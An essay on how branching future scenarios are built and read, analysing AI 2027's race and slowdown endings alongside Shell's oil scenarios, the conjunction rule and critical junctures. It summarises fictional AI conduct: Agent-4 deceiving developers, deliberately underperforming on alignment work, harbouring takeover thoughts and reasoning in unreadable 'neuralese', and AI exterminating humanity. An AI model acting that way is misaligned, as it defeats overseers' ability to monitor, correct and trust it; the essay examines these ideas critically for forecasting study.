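# Branching scenarios in forecasting: how race and slowdown endings are written, and what they do to judgement

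## What a branching scenario is and what it claims

A branching scenario is a story about the future that follows one course of events up to a chosen point and then continues in two or more ways. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which tells a single story about artificial intelligence from mid-2025 to October 2027. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that take over most of its research, and its staff then find evidence that the newest system, Agent-4, has deceived them about safety work. A Chinese rival is two months behind. The story divides when a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and in 2030 AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons.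 In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Researchers expose Agent-4, the company shuts it down, and its replacements lead to a superintelligence that obeys the committee, which uses its power largely for good.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds those experts. An AI is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it.

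Read side by side, the two endings suggest that two changed votes made the difference between survival and extinction. Whether a pair of stories can give anyone grounds to believe that depends on what kind of statement a scenario is.

### Forecasts and scenarios

A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent account of one way the future could go. An invented example shows how it differs from a forecast. An island depends on an ageing ferry, and its council will vote in 2030 on whether to build a bridge. Somebody asks whether a ferry will still serve the island in 2035.

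A forecaster could reply with a point forecast, which is a single answer, such as a 70% chance that a ferry will still be running. Or the forecaster could give a conditional forecast, which is the probability of one event given that another has happened, written P(A|B). The chance of a ferry in 2035 might be 10% if the council approves the bridge and 90% if the council rejects it. The two forecasts are consistent if approval has a 25% chance, because 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 90% = 70%. The conditional forecast is more informative because it shows how much the ferry's future depends on the vote.

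A scenario writer would tell a story instead. The ferry's engine fails in the winter of 2028, the islanders are cut off for six weeks, the council approves the bridge by one vote, and the ferry makes its last crossing in 2034. To turn this into a branching scenario, the writer keeps the bad winter as the shared trajectory (the part common to all branches), makes the vote the branch point, and adds an ending in which the council rejects the bridge by one vote and borrows money for an electric ferry.

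The scenario contains much less than the conditional forecast, although each of its endings also follows from one outcome of the vote. After rejecting the bridge, the council might buy a new ferry, repair the old one or pay for flights. The forecaster's 90% is the total probability of every path on which a ferry still runs. The written ending describes one of those paths and gives no probability for it.

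Scenarios on one subject form a branching scenario only if they share a past. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI comes to speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the major powers sign a binding safety agreement. The answers can combine in 512 ways. The team discarded the combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Two of these stories can differ on several questions at once, so a reader cannot trace the difference between them to a single event. *AI 2027* is laid out in a way that encourages readers to trace the difference between its endings to one event.

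### The conjunction rule

Detail costs probability. The conjunction rule states that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). For a longer story, one multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on:

P(A and B and C …) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B) × …

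If each step in a five-step story has an 80% chance of happening, conditional on all the steps before it, the story has a 64% chance of being true after two steps, 51% after three, 41% after four and about 33% after five. A reader who finds every step convincing should still bet about two to one against the whole story. Yet a vivid, detailed story can often seem more likely to people than a bare claim.

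The condition on the earlier steps matters because events in a good story tend to support one another. Once the first has happened, the next is much easier to believe. Five events that each have an 80% chance separately could have a joint probability anywhere from zero to 80%, depending on how they are connected. A critic who multiplies separate estimates for connected events will usually make a story look less probable than it is.

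Even with that allowance, a scenario on the scale of *AI 2027* has hundreds of steps, down to the count of votes and the number of copies of each AI, and the chance that all of them come true is practically zero. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, granted in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that anyone who tells a whole story will certainly get a great many things wrong. The story's probability depends on how much of it has to happen for it to count as true. It is far more likely that some company will find its best AI untrustworthy while a rival is close behind than that a committee will split 6–4 over the matter in October 2027.

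The two endings together can't be more likely than the trajectory they share. If that trajectory has a one-in-three chance, the endings have at most a one-in-three chance between them, and most of the probability lies in futures the scenario doesn't describe.

### What planners wanted from improbable stories

The people who developed scenarios knew that their scenarios were improbable, and mostly did not mind. Herman Kahn began using them in the 1950s as a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009), Kahn laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, which convinced the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, including some it could want. The word "scenario" then meant the outline of a play or film, and Kahn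 used it in nearly that sense.

Kahn (1967) wrote in *The Use of Scenarios* that a fairly long scenario can give an analyst a feeling for "the branching points dependent upon critical choices", which the analyst can then explore one by one. None of the benefits he listed requires the scenario to be likely. Writing one forces an analyst to deal with details that are easy to skip in abstract discussion, and working through even a few arbitrarily chosen cases can help. Scenarios can also stand in for case histories where real ones are scarce, as they are for nuclear war. Even an unrealistic scenario may be useful, because it can help people see that a possibility is unrealistic. Kahn also warned against keeping to the most probable course of events, because history is full of turns that observers would have found implausible beforehand.

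Kahn conceded that a scenario may do little or nothing for the possibilities it leaves out. He answered the charge that scenarios could be unrealistic enough to mislead by saying that analysts do not use them to predict. That is a fair defence of his own practice, but a writer who offers a scenario as a prediction cannot use it.

Pierre Wack, who ran scenario planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell in the 1970s, found that a story could be useful because it was improbable. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that his first attempts failed. For Shell's French business, he had combined two levels of gas supply with two government policies to get four futures, which gave managers nothing to act on. He then began to separate uncertain events from those that were already determined but had not yet happened. He gives the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about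 the rain knows that a flood will reach the cities downstream, and roughly on which day.

In September 1972 his team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. Three began with the same shock, a disruption of the oil supply around 1975, when a price agreement with the producing countries was due for renegotiation. They differed in what came next: private enterprise solved the problem, or governments did, or nobody did. This is close to a branching scenario, with one shared event and three continuations. In the other three the world somehow had enough oil, and the most instructive of these was one that the team called the "three-miracles" scenario. It required that:

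- exploration succeed everywhere at once, although Shell's own staff gave each oil province only a 30% chance of yielding the reserves needed;
- producing countries happily drain their one valuable resource to suit their customers;
- no war, accident or surge in demand ever call for spare capacity, because there would be none.

If there had been just three provinces, with independent outcomes, the first miracle alone would have had a chance of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%. Wack's team used the conjunction rule to show managers who planned to keep building refineries and ordering tankers how much that plan required them to believe.

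The shock came in the autumn of 1973, sooner than in the scenarios. Shell's reputation for foresight rests largely on this episode, but the reputation deserves some caution. The account comes from the man who led the planning, writing twelve years later, and he estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios before the crisis. Harvard Business Review (2013) concluded that scenario planning in Shell's style was never really about predicting the future. *Ghost in a Shell* (2020), a historian's study in *Business History Review*, argues that oil companies also took up thinking about the future to protect their interests during an upheaval in global capitalism, partly by managing what the public expected of them.

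Millett also records a change in what "scenario" meant. Kahn used the word for a sequence of events, while Wack and General Electric's Ian Wilson used it for alternative end states, regardless of the steps leading to them. The distinction matters for branching because only a sequence of events can divide at a particular moment. *AI 2027* is a scenario in Kahn's sense.

Its direct forerunner is *What 2026 looks like*, an essay Kokotajlo published in August 2021. He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He observed that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas reality runs forwards. He expected the world to diverge from his account quickly, and claimed only that he knew of no equally detailed story that was clearly more plausible. That claim is compatible with the arithmetic above, since the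 most likely of a million detailed stories may still be very unlikely.

The essay did better than he expected. He and Collier agreed in their conversation that he had foreseen the fight over chip exports to China (two years late) and the move from making models bigger to letting them run longer before they answer. He had also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into hostile territories, which did not happen. He thinks that writing the essay taught him things. For example, he thought to ask how chatbots would come to describe themselves only when his story reached the year when they would be doing it.

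### Three claims a branch can make

*What 2026 looks like* describes a single course of events and shows no decision that determines the outcome. *AI 2027* introduces contingency by branching. An outcome is contingent on an earlier event or choice if a different event or choice would have led to a different outcome.

A writer who gives a story two endings may be claiming that each of them could happen, that one of them is likely, or that the outcome depends on what people choose. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need quite different support. One believable path is enough to show that the island could keep a ferry, but showing that it probably will requires a probability that covers all the paths, which no single story can provide.

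To show that the ferry's survival depends on the council's vote, one has to compare its chances after approval with its chances after rejection, keeping everything before the vote the same. If the ferry has a 10% chance of surviving after approval and a 90% chance after rejection, the vote matters enormously, even though approval is unlikely. If the islanders would keep a ferry for heavy freight with or without a bridge, so that both chances were 90%, the vote would hardly matter. A writer could still write the same two endings, one with a ferry and one without.

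A contingent outcome need not depend on anyone's choice, either. If a storm could sink the ferry in 2029, the ferry's survival is contingent on the weather, which nobody chooses.

*AI 2027* mixes these claims. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it one of many possible futures, but they also say they aimed for predictive accuracy. They wrote the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful way things could go. So they offer the race ending partly as a prediction and the slowdown ending mainly as a possibility. The timing is also less certain than the title suggests. According to AI 2027's *Footnotes*, the story roughly follows the timing for AGI that the team thought single most likely, but the dates by which each member gave AGI an even chance of arriving ranged from 2028 to 2035.

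Readers are most likely to remember the claim about choice, which has the least support. The summary of AI 2027 ends with eight takeaways, on subjects from the theft of AI models to the concentration of power, but none includes an estimate of how much the outcome depends on the committee's decision. The 6–4 votes imply that it depends almost entirely on that decision. That may be right, but the implication comes from where the writers chose to split the story.

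A scenario can also serve as advice, and then it has to meet a different standard. In July 2026 the same team published a second long story, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team considers this plausible enough to aim for, and it can be worth aiming for even if the governments will probably do something else. But there is no point in urging them to act unless the outcome depends on what they do.

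## Writing the trajectory that the branches share

Writers make most of a branching scenario's assumptions before it branches. By the time the committee votes in *AI 2027*, they have already decided how capable Agent-4 is, what its goals are and how close its rivals are, and both endings build on those decisions. There are two main ways to write this shared part. Writers can start from the present and keep asking what happens next, or they can list the big uncertainties and then write a story for each combination of outcomes that seems worth exploring.

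### Asking what happens next

The first method is a kind of forward simulation, which Kokotajlo had tried before. In *Vignettes workshop* (2021), he proposed that participants write plausible histories of the future and then criticise the implausible parts of each other's. One of his sample criticisms was "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" His own contribution grew into *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year history.

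His team wrote *AI 2027* in the same way, with more people and more time. Eli Lifland, a co-author, told Filan in a 2026 interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that he wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the period after that, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the story and started again, which Kokotajlo and colleagues say they did many times.

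Starting again lets a writer replace early guesses, which in forward simulation constrain everything after them. A writer may reach 2027 in the scenario before finding that something in 2025 has led to an absurd result. Early guesses can also go out of date before the scenario is finished. In jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo recalled that an earlier draft had SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, becoming law. The bill failed, and the published story has almost no meaningful regulation of AI.

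The team tested the story with tabletop exercises, structured role-plays in which participants act for governments, companies or other parties in an unfolding crisis. When the writers reached the strangest parts of 2027, they paused to play several games before writing more. They considered using the events of one game as the plot, but wrote their own and borrowed ideas from the games. In one game, the players had advanced AI build reliable lie detectors. Two rival governments could then question each other's leaders about whether they were cheating on a treaty, which made a treaty much easier to agree on. A president also used the detectors to test his subordinates' loyalty, and the results led to a coup and a counter-coup. Kokotajlo said the team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then.

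Kokotajlo and colleagues count about 25 exercises and over 100 people who commented on drafts, including dozens of AI policy experts and dozens of technical experts. AI Futures Project's *About Us* mentions "more than a dozen" exercises and hundreds of reviewers, so the numbers are imprecise. The largest round of comments came at the end of December 2024, soon after the team wrote the draft that became the published text.

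This kind of testing is good at finding moves that the writers have overlooked, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely those moves are. An exercise lasts four hours, has 8 to 14 players and starts in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team chose that date because it is the last period in the story that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Games from this same start have gone in very different directions. The AI follows human intentions in some and is misaligned in others. Some games include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have escalated to a world war.

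The shared trajectory continues for another six months after that starting point. Both endings take the events of those months as given, although the team had seen game after game take a different course from April 2027.

### Which forecasts came first

The *AI 2027* website also has numerical forecasts of computing power, AI's future goals, when AI will automate coding, and how long it will then take to reach superintelligence (the "takeoff"). Lifland told Filan that the team had made only some of these forecasts before writing the story to fit them.

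The team did much of the work on computing power early and copied the results into the story. Those figures were also easy to revise, since a different number of chips rarely changes the plot. The story also drew on the forecast of AI goals. The writers didn't know what goals their AIs would have, so they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely, which was that the AIs would come to value, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal. Lifland recalled giving that hypothesis a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

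The other two forecasts, on timelines and takeoff, came later and had less influence. The takeoff forecast helped to space out the milestones between automated coding and superintelligence, but Lifland said that otherwise the two forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. Moving the story to 2028, or making the takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have required a lot of rewriting.

The year came from Kokotajlo. When the project began, his median forecast for AGI was 2027, meaning he gave it an even chance of arriving by then. He thought that AIs were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that developers had hardly begun to train them for those. He also knew of no benchmark that would still be hard for AI after 2027.

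The later forecasting work changed the authors' minds in opposite directions, but the story stayed in 2027. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo moved his median later, to 2028, in February 2025, mainly because an argument Lifland was developing for the timelines forecast convinced him. Lifland had been at 2035 in mid-2024, but early versions of the same forecast gave earlier dates than he expected, and by publication he was at 2031.

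Several critics found mistakes in the timelines forecast. Correcting those mistakes doesn't refute the story's date, because the date never depended on the forecast. But the forecast also supports the date less than a reader of the website might think.

The forecast is sensitive to an assumption that nobody can check closely, too. It extrapolates the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that an AI completes half the time. Lifland gave a 45% weight to exponential growth, in which each doubling takes equally long, and 45% to faster growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. The remaining 10% went to slower growth. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes a fraction r of the time before it, then infinitely many doublings take

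d + dr + dr² + … = d / (1 − r) months.

If the first doubling takes six months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months, or after 30 months if each is 20% shorter. The team's models mostly measure progress by computing power and efficiency, not by the calendar, but the effect is similar. Lifland set the percentage partly by fitting past data and partly by intuition about, for example, how much more skill a 500-year task needs than a 100-year one. That leaves room for a wide range of dates.

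### Starting from a list of uncertainties

In the simplest form of the matrix method, a team picks two uncertainties, gives each two possible outcomes and writes a story for each of the four combinations. Wack's first scenarios for Shell's French business had this form.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents its scenarios in much the same way. They vary in speed (either AI research automates itself and progress is fast, or progress levels off) and in concentration (either one dominant actor controls advanced AI, or several compete). The five main scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff, each have two endings.

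In Plateau, AI companies run short of good training data and money. Early in 2027 the leading company gambles on one last training run, using five times the computing power of any public model. In one ending the run disappoints, investment collapses and people get used to cheap, modest AI. In the other it succeeds, a competitor releases a similar model for anyone to download, and hackers remove its safeguards.

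The two variables are a guide for readers. They can't by themselves produce five scenarios, because two variables with two outcomes each give only four combinations. CFG began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and reduced them to the nine yes-or-no questions described earlier. It removed factors it saw mainly as causes of the others, such as a global economic crisis or a Chinese move against Taiwan, and factors it saw mainly as effects, such as job losses. Some of the removed factors came back as events in individual stories.

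To reduce the number of combinations from 512, the team looked for pairs and triplets of answers that did not belong together. Ruling out one pair leaves seven questions free, so it removes 2⁷ = 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. This is efficient, but it also means that a single doubtful judgement can remove that many possible futures.

CFG judged, for example, that the United States and China would not enter an AI arms race unless AI could speed up AI research at least threefold. In *AI 2027*, China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, when AI has made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only 50% faster. If the American government had done the same and progress had then stalled, the story would have ended in one of the combinations that CFG removed.

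The team also left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, though it did not consider these futures unlikely. The ten endings were therefore chosen for their usefulness, and counting how many go badly does not show how likely a bad outcome is. CFG considered giving probabilities and decided against it.

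Once the team had its outlines, it wrote each story year by year. Stories that began alike shared the same text until a distinctive event separated them. Twenty experts then commented. The first version of Arms Race led to acute conflict, but some of them suggested that a long stand-off was also possible, so CFG kept both as separate endings.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts, and CFG generally used *AI 2027*'s projections of computing power as an upper limit for its own. Agreement between the two projects is therefore not independent confirmation.

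### What each method can miss

Forward simulation fixes the starting point and leaves the ending open. It can raise questions nobody would have thought to list. In an earlier, unpublished scenario, Kokotajlo realised that once one company pulls ahead, the companies behind it have a reason to call for safety rules. But a writer who keeps choosing the most plausible next step will never reach a future that begins with a less plausible one. If AI progress has a 30% chance of stalling in 2026, a single forward story will probably leave that out, and so will every branch later written from it.

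The matrix method covers the stall because somebody wrote down both the "yes" and the "no" answers. It can miss anything that isn't on the list, and allowing only two answers loses a lot of information. AI that speeds up research 2.9 times gets the same "no" as AI that doesn't speed it up at all, and the answers don't record which event came first.

The writers also know roughly where each story has to end. This makes the method similar to backcasting, in which you choose a future and work out the steps that lead to it. A skilled writer can find steps to almost any ending. Kokotajlo told Collier that in forward writing you sometimes set out to describe a possibility you believe in and find that you can't fix the plot holes. Writers are less likely to discover this when their outline already fixes the ending.

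### The likeliest year and the middle year

For a date forecast, the mode is the single most likely year, and the median is the year in which the cumulative probability first passes 50%. The two can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030, and the forecaster thinks there is a 77% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

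Forecasts of AGI often have this lopsided shape, because it can arrive only a few years sooner than expected but many decades later. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed to two public forecasting sites where the mode was around the end of 2027 and the median was 2031.

*AI 2027* depicts something close to its authors' mode. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten when the scenario came out, that the team kept the date after Kokotajlo's median moved because 2027 was still his mode, "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four-fifths of the probability lies with slower ones. Both descriptions can be right, as in the invented forecast above, where 2027 is the most likely year for AGI but the chance of AGI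 by the end of that year is only 23%.

Many readers took the title as a firm prediction anyway. In January 2026, AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian* and other outlets had implied the team was confident about 2027. Several had also compared the team's old mode with its new median and reported the difference as a delay. The same comparison could make the forecaster in the example appear to have pushed back their AGI forecast by three years, even if the forecast had not changed.

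The journalists made real errors, but the team had made the scenario easy to misread. AI 2027 was published with its warning about medians in the first footnote, and the team didn't move it to the foreword until November 2025. Lifland accepts that the name contributed to the misreading. In April 2025, Harms predicted that people would look back on the story as too fast, and wished the authors had said so more prominently.

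Harms also thought that the method made the story move too fast. People who plan a building project by imagining the most plausible course of each step usually finish late, an error known as the planning fallacy. He argued that an unexpected event can speed AI up, but by less than a war or strict regulation can slow it down.

For example, suppose a project has two steps, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking five. One year is both the mode and the median for each step, so a writer who picks either value at each step will have the project finish in two years. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing that quickly is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. There is a 48% chance that exactly one step is slow, which makes six years both the mode and the median for the whole project.

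Lifland's own forecasts have this property. His median dates for automated coding and for AGI are about three years apart, but his median estimate of the time between them is about 1.25 years.

The result changes if the steps tend to be fast or slow together. If they always match, the project has a 60% chance of taking two years, and the simple story is right. Lifland believes that the main steps to superintelligence are strongly correlated. If automating coding takes surprisingly little computing power and research, the next steps probably will too. This is a good reply to Harms about technical progress, but it doesn't cover wars, recessions and new laws, which can delay even an easy technology.

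### A story with too few surprises

Listing the most likely event at every point can also produce a story in which too little happens, as Lifland told Filan. Suppose a shock, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips, has a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome for each month will never include it, but the chance of 24 months without one is 0.97²⁴, or about 48%. With three independent kinds of shock, each at 3% a month, the chance of two years without any of them is 0.97⁷², or about 11%.

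Over the 30 months from the publication of *AI 2027* to its branch point, the figures would be 40% for one kind of shock and 6% for three.

The quiet story, with no shocks, is still the most likely single history, but the most likely number of shocks is two. With three kinds of shock over 24 months, there are 72 occasions on which a shock could happen. Any particular history with exactly two shocks, such as a war in the third month and a market crash in the twentieth, is about a thousand times less probable than the history with none. But there are 2,556 ways to place two shocks among 72 occasions, and together they have a probability of about 27%, compared with 11% for no shocks.

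A writer can avoid the problem by deciding on the broad features first and the details afterwards. For instance, the writer could include two shocks because two is a typical number, then pick which ones, knowing that the choice is close to arbitrary. The *AI 2027* team did something like this with the AI's goals, deciding whether the AI would be misaligned before choosing a specific goal. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of having the goals its developers intended and a 10% chance of having each of six kinds of misaligned goal. Someone who chose the likeliest item from the whole list would write about a well-behaved AI, even though misalignment has a 60% chance.

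They were less thorough with outside events. Lifland thinks they should perhaps have included more "crazy things", but any specific shock will probably turn out to be wrong, and critics can then point to it. Harms, who called the scenario "unrealistically smooth", also thought a few strange events would make the story more realistic overall but less accurate in its details. In a scenario with branches, I expect the smoothness to do more harm than a wrong guess, because without outside shocks the characters' decisions are almost the only thing that can change the story's course.

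### When the shared part is wrong

An error in the shared trajectory affects every branch, but not always equally. Suppose *AI 2027* is right about everything except the date, and the committee votes in 2031. Both endings would come four years later, and the contrast between them might survive. But the extra time could change the odds within each branch, since researchers would know more about controlling AI and governments might have passed laws. Harms recalls Kokotajlo saying that he is much less pessimistic about superintelligence if it arrives after 2030.

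Other errors undermine only one of the endings. The story puts OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind it. MIRI's Harms thinks this is badly wrong and expects the leading companies to stay close together, because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results, and spies steal secrets. If several companies are only weeks behind, a committee that controls one of them can't slow the field down by voting. The slowdown ending would then lose its main premise, but the race ending would still hold as long as some company carried on.

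The opposite happens if the writers are wrong about Agent-4 and its goals are the ones its developers intended. Continuing to use it then doesn't lead to extinction, so the race ending no longer follows. In both cases the vote matters much less than it does in the story, even though the mistake is in a part of the story set months earlier.

More starting stories help with this, but writing more endings to the same story doesn't fix it, because every ending attached to October 2027 has the same past. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that he hoped other people's scenarios would add up to a real tree of possibilities, but his team's contest drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

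CFG's five main scenarios offer some of that protection. Plateau assumes that AI agents will keep losing track of long tasks. By the rough figures Lifland and Filan exchanged, the best AIs' time horizon instead rose from about two hours to 14 in a year. That weakens the case for both of Plateau's endings, whichever way its last training run goes, but not for the other scenarios' eight endings.

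## Choosing the point where the futures divide

The shared trajectory of *AI 2027* ends in a dispute about evidence. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times the speed of human thought. Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and also handles the company's cybersecurity. Warning signs then begin to accumulate.

An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some alignment tasks (work on giving AIs the goals their developers intend). Noise normally makes a system perform worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been doing the work badly on purpose. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity detect thoughts about deception and takeover when its tasks give it no reason for them. The safety team has also built deliberately misaligned models and found that the company's training would leave them misaligned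 without anyone being able to tell.

All of this evidence is circumstantial, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write in an appendix that there is "no smoking gun". The probes are prone to false alarms, and the deliberately misaligned models show only that OpenBrain would miss a deceptive AI, not that it has one. The less worried staff add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 watches it in a secure data centre.

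Reasonable people could read this evidence very differently. Suppose two committee members both start with a 30% probability that Agent-4 is misaligned, and both expect 80% of misaligned AIs to show warning signs like these. One thinks 40% of safe AIs would show them too, so her probability of misalignment rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or 46%. The other thinks 10% of safe AIs would, which gives 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or 77%. They disagree about how reliable the probes are, and nobody at OpenBrain can settle that.

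### The October 2027 vote

OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but the Chinese company DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower then gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign governments demand a pause, and the White House changes its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee that will decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

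The worried researchers ask the committee to end all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents reply that slowing down would give up America's lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

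The committee splits 6–4 in both endings, so if two members of the majority changed sides, one result would become the other. If only one did, the vote would be tied.

The earlier story prepares the reader for either result. In mid-2026, DeepCent is about six months behind. China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, retaliatory American cyberattacks fail to do serious damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August, the White House believes it will lose catastrophically to China if it stops developing better AI. OpenBrain has meanwhile grown used to putting the burden of proof on anyone with a safety concern, and has sidelined or fired some of the staff who sympathise with such concerns. These events make a vote to continue easy to believe.

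Earlier events in the scenario also lead up to a vote to slow down. In July, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60% disapprove. In August, the President, who is used to flatterers who later betray him, wonders whether the AIs are doing the same. The government prepares for a slowdown before the committee meets. Officials agree with OpenBrain on an emergency shutdown system, discuss what an arms control treaty might look like, and draw up a plan to hand the data centres of rival American companies to OpenBrain.

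Agent-4 makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so two months at that rate brings more progress than eight years at the old one. This pace supports both sides, since it is a good reason to fear both Agent-4 and the loss of a two-month lead.

The earlier story doesn't explain why the committee votes differently in the two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the slowdown vote to public pressure and the committee's own fear of misalignment, but the public is just as angry in the race ending, and the committee has heard the same briefing. Kokotajlo and colleagues also don't say which two members change sides or why.

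### Why ten people, and why then

The point where a scenario's futures divide resembles what political scientists call a critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines this as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. Before and after it, institutions, economic conditions and habits put more limits on what people can do.

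Capoccia and Kelemen also think a juncture usually depends on a few powerful people. The history of European traffic fits this view. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it across much of the continent. Economists, by contrast, often explain lasting patterns by the accumulation of small accidents. In one well-known example, drivers on an island choose a side of the road more or less at random until one side gets far enough ahead that everyone joins it.

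Their best case is Germany in January 1933. The historian Henry Turner studied the thirty days before Hitler became chancellor and identified barely a dozen people whose decisions mattered. Turner concluded that a return to full democracy was no longer possible, but that a military regime was. He also found from documents that these men had been free to choose and had not acted for powerful interests behind the scenes.

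The main advantage of a committee as a branch point is that its small size makes this sort of checking possible. Readers can easily trace the outcome to the votes of ten people, but they couldn't trace it to the behaviour of a hundred million voters. *AI 2027* makes less use of this advantage than it could. Unlike Turner's dozen, the committee's members have no names, ambitions or grudges, so a reader can't ask whether any particular member could have voted differently.

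Capoccia and Kelemen judge how critical a juncture is by how far it raises the probability of the outcome and how long its effects last compared with the juncture itself. A decision that raises the probability from 10% to 60% is more critical than one that raises it from 90% to 95%, even if the larger change comes years earlier. As for duration, a month of decisions in Germany led to a regime that lasted twelve years. In *AI 2027*, a debate within a single month leads to extinction in mid-2030, so its effects last about thirty times as long as the debate. The change in the probability of extinction is harder to judge because the scenario doesn't give it.

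Giving the choice to a committee also has a drawback, because a dramatic final decision draws attention away from earlier ones. In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, the political scientist Levy (2015) compares this to a player who drops what could have been the winning pass. The drop may well have lost the team the game, but so did countless earlier plays, and the last cause in a chain isn't always the most important.

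*AI 2027* has several earlier events that would have made good branch points. In February 2027, the President decides against nationalising OpenBrain and only tightens its security requirements, too late to stop the theft. In August, China sounds out American diplomats about a treaty, without success. Agent-4's scheming could also have gone undiscovered, since Kokotajlo and colleagues think it "very plausible" that nobody would catch an AI like this. The memo, committee and vote all depend on that discovery. A fork at any of these points would have given the story a different lesson, about security, diplomacy or detection.

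The best point to divide the futures may be OpenBrain's decision in March 2027 to let its AI think in "neuralese", streams of numbers that humans can't read. OpenBrain does this because it works better than thinking in written English. It hardly looks like a decision, since it appears in the story as a technical breakthrough. But in the slowdown ending, the researchers' main repair is to take neuralese out again.

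Real junctures can be just as dull. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that one of the most important moments in the growth of European law was the inclusion of Article 177 in the Treaty of Rome, which lets national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official suggested the article, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effects. Scenario writers will naturally prefer a tense meeting to a clause about court procedure as a branch point, so written futures probably contain too many forks that everyone notices at the time.

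### Tests from imagined pasts

Much like scenario writers, historians who ask what would have happened if Germany had won the Battle of the Marne change one event and have to say what follows, with no way to observe it. The historian E. H. Carr dismissed such exercises as parlour games. According to Levy's summary, Carr argued that the choice of turning point is arbitrary, the consequences are speculative, and writers tend to find whatever suits their existing views.

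Levy thinks that rules can reduce these faults, and credits *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) with the first systematic set. Three of its rules matter most for a written fork. The change should be as small as possible, it should be compatible with everything the writer holds fixed, including the other assumptions the writer has to make, and its consequences should follow from regularities that people have good reason to believe in.

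The vote is a suitably small change. Failed assassinations and close elections are the standard examples of small changes, because they replace one person or decision and leave the rest of society as it was. A few different ballots in Florida could have made Al Gore US president in 2001. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a much worse starting point, because whatever had made it democratic would also have changed much else. For policy choices, Capoccia and Kelemen give the example of considering only options that were "available, considered, and narrowly defeated", and slowing down meets all three conditions in the race ending.

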